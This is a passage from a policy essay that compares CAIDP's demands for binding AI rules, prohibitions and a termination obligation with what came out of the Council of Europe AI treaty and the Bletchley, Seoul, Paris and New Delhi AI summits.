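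The exemption for national security is a wider gap. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law.

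The treaty contains neither of the other hard rules that CAIDP wanted. It doesn't ban any use of AI, and only requires parties to assess whether certain uses need a ban or moratorium. None of its articles resembles the Termination Obligation. Because it exempts research, it would apply to a dangerous frontier model late, if at all.

CAIDP's verdict on the treaty in 2024 was mixed. That spring the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the draft but regretted that it treated public and private bodies differently, which it called "a significant loophole". The Assembly proposed limiting the security exemption and urged every member state to apply the treaty fully to companies. In CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, Caunes congratulated the Assembly on listening to civil society and asked the Council's ministers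 to adopt its recommendations.

The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and kept the separate approach to private companies. CAIDP still backed the treaty. In *Endorse the AI Treaty!*, it invites people to call on countries to sign and ratify the treaty "as soon as possible", without asking for amendments first.

By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe had announced no further ratification by 24 November. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states, and the European Union is not a member state. Even if four more signatories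 ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

### More than a declaration?

Some of CAIDP's allies thought the exemptions left the treaty with little substance. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented the Council's conference of international NGOs, compared it to an "(empty) eggshell". ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) objected to the security exemption, the double standard for companies and duties that might be too vague to enforce. Before the treaty was adopted, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked the negotiators to reconsider both exemptions, as ANSA (2024) reported. The argument is that the treaty may bind a government to little more than a declaration would if the government can leave out its security services and choose its own measures for companies.

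CAIDP's answer has to be pieced together from its campaign and Rotenberg's writing. Its main point is that the treaty, unlike the guidelines and recommendations that came before it, legally binds the states that ratify it. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, also stresses this. CAIDP also treats the treaty as a beginning. Its campaign page quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who welcomed "a ground level of agreement". Rotenberg wrote in 2025 that the next critical steps after ratification would be to implement and enforce the treaty's rights, and he pointed to its provisions for reporting, oversight and possible updates. The history of the Council's data protection treaty gives some support to this hope. It opened for signature in 1981, governments agreed to modernise it in 2018, and 55 states have now ratified the original.

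The answer is convincing where public authorities use AI outside national security. A government that ratifies the treaty must provide remedies, submit to independent oversight and report on its conduct within two years, and it can make almost no reservations. None of the three summit declarations imposes similar duties. The answer is much weaker for private companies, which build most frontier models, because so much depends on what each government chooses to do. Until the treaty enters into force, it binds its signatories to little more than the Bletchley Declaration does.

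### Red lines since 2024

Rotenberg called for "red lines for certain A.I. applications" in the New York Times in 2019. The term "red lines" has since become common among people who worry about advanced AI. In September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people backed the call, which set a deadline of the end of 2026 for an international agreement on binding limits.

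The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes among its examples a "termination principle", which it credits to the Universal Guidelines. This version is stricter than the original and would prohibit the development of any system that people could not immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of it. This closes the gap in the 2018 wording, because a developer would have to show before an emergency that its switch works. A major drawback, which the original did not have, is that a strict reading would ban all open-weight models, including ones that pose little danger, because no developer can recall published weights.

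Someone would still have to decide what counts as "meaningful" control. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, a group that helps civil society organisations use AI, proposed a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, verification methods that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to enforce it. Such a treaty would take the decision away from the companies, but it depends on governments giving an international body access to their most valuable AI systems.

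CAIDP's recent work has concentrated on the UN and the treaty. It sent statements on AI governance to the General Assembly in September 2025 and to the UN human rights chief in October, and its calendar lists an October event on AI red lines at the University of California, Berkeley. CAIDP is also asking the UN Human Rights Council to appoint a special rapporteur, an independent expert who would investigate and report on AI and human rights. A rapporteur could not ban AI systems or shut them down, but could publicly name governments that use AI for the purposes they agreed to reject in 2021.

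## The outcomes compared with the demands

Rotenberg's first publication after Bletchley was a post of 6 November 2023 titled "That Was The Week That Was". The title suggests a review of the whole week, which also included President Biden's executive order on AI and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, both issued two days before the summit opened. Judging by CAIDP's list of his publications, his other writing that autumn was on different subjects. He replied in Foreign Affairs to an article by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on AI and power, and in December he and Okezue Bell wrote in The Hill about what was holding up AI legislation in Congress.

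CAIDP's web page on Bletchley has no assessment of the outcome. Neither Rotenberg nor CAIDP appears to have published an assessment of Seoul or Paris. CAIDP often writes to international meetings, including the 2025 G7 summit, but its list of statements has none addressed to the Seoul or Paris summits. In the three weeks after Paris closed, it wrote to India's technology ministry about AI governance and to the California Assembly about data centres' energy use.

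CAIDP's summaries of progress in AI policy give some idea of how much the summits mattered to it. Its April 2025 Index lists eight key developments of 2024, including the AI treaty, the European Union's AI Act and the African Union's AI strategy, but not the Seoul summit. In May 2026 Rotenberg listed five examples of international cooperation on AI and also left out the summits. Three of the five (UNESCO's Recommendation, the OECD AI Principles and the G7's Hiroshima process) have no legal force either, so he can't have left the summits out just because they were voluntary. He did count hosting one as a point in Britain's favour, though, so he probably considers them useful but minor.

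CAIDP clearly did not think governments had met its demands. Two months after the Paris summit, it again recommended the treaty, prohibitions and a Termination Obligation, as well as a right to contest adverse decisions. In *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, Yoder and Randolph (2025) wrote on CAIDP's behalf that there was now near-global consensus on transparency, accountability and fairness. They saw the remaining challenge as how quickly governments implemented and enforced these principles.

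### The wording of the three texts

The table compares CAIDP's demands with the texts of the Bletchley Declaration, the leaders' declaration and company pledges from Seoul, and the Paris statement. CAIDP did not make this comparison.

| Demand | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | A role for civil society, without details | A promise to include a wide range of stakeholders | Support for inclusive dialogue on governance |
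| Fairness | Fairness, accountability and bias: urgent, but a matter for other forums | No mention of fairness or bias | No mention of fairness or bias |
| Human rights | Human rights and privacy, but not democracy | Human rights, privacy, the rule of law and democratic values | Human rights and human rights law, but not democracy or privacy |
| Prohibitions and termination | None | None from governments; companies pledge to hold back models whose risks they cannot reduce enough | None |
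| Binding duties | None | None | None |

Bletchley had the narrowest agenda of the three summits, yet its declaration has the most about fairness. The signatories noted that AI was already being used in housing, employment, education and justice. Hickok and Rotenberg had given almost the same list five weeks earlier, with credit included. The signatories called fairness, accountability, bias and privacy "critically important" and urgent. But their own programme of work had only two parts, a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and national policies for dealing with them. They agreed with CAIDP about the problem but left it to other forums.

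One phrase in the Declaration went against CAIDP's position. The signatories recognised that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. "Pro-innovation" was the British government's term for the light-touch policy that CAIDP had criticised, so ministers could now cite 28 countries and the European Union in support of that policy.

Amnesty International was also dissatisfied with the Declaration's treatment of rights. In *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, the organization welcomed the references to rights but feared that they were "mere lip service", because the signatories had not mentioned their obligations under existing human rights law. This is a good objection, because most of these governments already had legal duties to protect people from discrimination, and a text that omits those duties makes equal treatment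 look like a new aspiration.

The Seoul leaders came closest to what Hickok and Rotenberg had wanted on democracy. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten countries and the European Union called for cooperation to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights. The Bletchley and Paris texts do not mention democracy. China signed both of them but not the Seoul leaders' declaration, which supports the suspicion that only a smaller summit can endorse democratic values. But the smaller group did not adopt the rest of CAIDP's agenda. Its declaration does not mention fairness, bias or accountability, which all appear in the Bletchley text.

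The texts do not reliably show who took part. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) praised Bletchley for including governments such as those of Brazil, Kenya and Rwanda, but found that the guests from outside government were mostly European and American.

France did much better at including civil society. The French foreign ministry counted more than 800 participants, including NGOs from around the world, in the groups that had met regularly since the summer of 2024 to prepare for Paris. CAIDP had asked Sunak for something similar, writing that civil society should help shape the next steps. Still, participation had limited effect on the Paris statement. In a public consultation before the summit, citizens and experts had prioritized clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI, but governments adopted none.

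### The company pledges in Seoul

The sixteen companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Their promise to hold back a model in the extreme case depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself, beyond which it considers a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out its thresholds and how it meant to keep its models below them.

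This is the closest thing to a prohibition agreed at the three summits. It allows for the "no go" decision that Randolph and Rotenberg wanted from impact assessments, and it applies before a model's release, earlier than the Termination Obligation would.

The weakness is that the company also tests its own model and decides whether it has crossed the line. A competitor's release gives the company a reason to be lenient at every stage. The pledge also covers only severe risks, so a model that helped a lender reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods would probably not reach any company's threshold, however many people it affected.

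In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders "welcome" their own statement on safety science but only "note" the companies' pledge, which in diplomatic texts means acknowledging it without endorsing it. Randolph and Rotenberg, writing less than four months after Seoul, did not mention the pledge.

Jackson's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* cites research finding that companies keep such promises only about 52% of the time. The article mentions both Seoul and companies' earlier pledges to the White House, so the figure is only a rough guide to the Seoul commitments. Still, it suggests that voluntary promises have some value but cannot replace rules.

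### Rights without duties in Paris

The Paris result is the hardest of the three to judge by CAIDP's standards. The statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), describes a summit that would enable AI to be "human rights based". The signatories also wanted AI to be inclusive, wanted to avoid market concentration, and recognised a need to understand how AI affects jobs. They took a much broader view of AI's effects on people than the organisers of Bletchley did.

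The signatories committed to much less than their language suggests. They mentioned respect for human rights law only as one of several matters for "a global reflection", which partly answers Amnesty's complaint about Bletchley. The concrete measures were a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on the energy that AI uses, and a network of observatories on AI and work. These may well be useful, but none would give the rejected loan applicant a way to find out why the lender had turned her down or to contest the decision. On safety, the signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

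The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts are slightly higher, probably because some governments signed later. The United States and Britain did not sign, although Hickok and Rotenberg had wanted those two countries to lead on democratic AI policy.

A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but had declined to sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. The American government gave no detailed reason, but Vice President JD Vance explained its general position in his speech to the summit, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off and objecting to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. A commentator in *Weekly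 Roundup (February 12, 2025)* (2025) thought that the United States did not want to be part of anything multilateral, and that Britain may have disliked the shift to a broader range of safety issues.

The two governments refused to sign for different reasons, neither of which had much to do with what CAIDP wanted. Britain wanted more attention to security. The United States objected to regulation, an objection that would have applied even more strongly to the bans and binding duties that CAIDP favours. The statement created no legal duties, but the refusals showed that the governments that had signed at Bletchley could no longer all agree even on a non-binding text.

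A signature in Paris is also a poor measure of how a government treats people. China signed, although Rotenberg has criticised it for social scoring and his 2026 Index puts it in the fourth of five tiers. Britain refused to sign and is in the top tier. The United States fell to the third tier, but Rotenberg attributed this to its withdrawal from international AI commitments and the repeal of Biden's executive order, and did not mention the Paris statement. None of the Index's twelve metrics measures whether a country has signed a summit declaration. By CAIDP's own method, the missing signatures matter less than a government's laws and its record on the treaty.

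The Paris summit disappointed people on both sides of the Bletchley argument. In New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, Nicolás Grossman of the Global Center on AI Governance described warnings that ethics and human rights had lost priority on the agenda, though he thought several side events tempered that impression. From the safety side, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argued that Paris had turned to boosterism and abandoned the caution of the earlier meetings.

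Hickok and Rotenberg feared that the safety agenda would crowd out the fairness agenda. Safety had a much smaller place in Paris, so fairness should have gained there if safety had been the main obstacle. Instead, much of the attention went to investment and adoption. One summit is limited evidence, and the politics of AI had changed in other ways by 2025. But Paris suggests that governments' desire for growth competes with both agendas, and that people who care about either have reason to support the other.

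### What the voluntary summits achieved

The main argument for such meetings is that governments have to understand a technology before they can regulate it well. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* made this case just after Bletchley. Governments often need time to gather information and weigh their options, and the new institutes in Britain, the United States and Singapore could help them. A binding treaty on frontier models would have taken years to negotiate, and in 2023 nobody knew quite what it should require. The summits produced public testing bodies within months. They also led to Bengio's report, which gave governments a source of evidence independent of the companies.

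The institutes have lasted, but some have changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that government-backed safety or security institutes have spread to more countries, though progress on responsible AI overall has been uneven and slower than the spread of AI. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Later in 2025, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes are Bletchley's most durable product, but they serve the safety agenda, and Britain's explicitly leaves out a central part of the fairness agenda.

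Many of the companies that signed in Seoul published safety frameworks. The idea has since entered European regulation through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, which asks makers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety and security framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way for companies to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Seoul summit deserves only some of the credit, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks before it.

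This history suggests that voluntary commitments can be useful. A practice that companies adopt voluntarily can show legislators what is feasible, and a law can later make it compulsory. The danger is that governments treat the voluntary version as sufficient. Civil society organisations had a similar concern about an industry proposal for an interim "AI pact" in Europe, which they opposed because they believed it would undermine democratic decision-making. The European Union avoided this danger because its AI Act was already well advanced when the companies made their pledges. Britain, which hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, had no comparable law under way.

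The defence is also stronger for some of CAIDP's demands than for others. Testing dangerous models was a new and technical problem, so it made sense to begin with research and voluntary cooperation. Governments had much less excuse for putting off rules on fairness. Discrimination in lending was an old and well-understood problem, governments had decades of experience with anti-discrimination and data protection law, and the Universal Guidelines had been available since 2018.

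### New Delhi, 2026

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The organisers gave Hickok a speaking slot, which CAIDP had not had at Bletchley, but there is little sign that civil society gained more power over the result. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on ‘Domination’*, approved of the summit's theme of inclusive growth, though most of their article was about the United States. They wrote that in five years of publishing the Index they had not seen a sharper reversal in any country's AI strategy.

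Other groups criticized India, the host, more harshly. Before the summit, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) presented a report, written with the Internet Freedom Foundation, on the gap between India's official statements and its use of AI for surveillance and discrimination against minorities. Amnesty International's *India’s AI Impact Summit Fails to Rein in Destructive Practices* (2026) made much the same complaint afterward. Tech Policy Press' *AI Impact Summit Commitments Must Counter AI Unreality in Politics* (2026) reported that technology leaders committed more than $200 billion to India's AI infrastructure.
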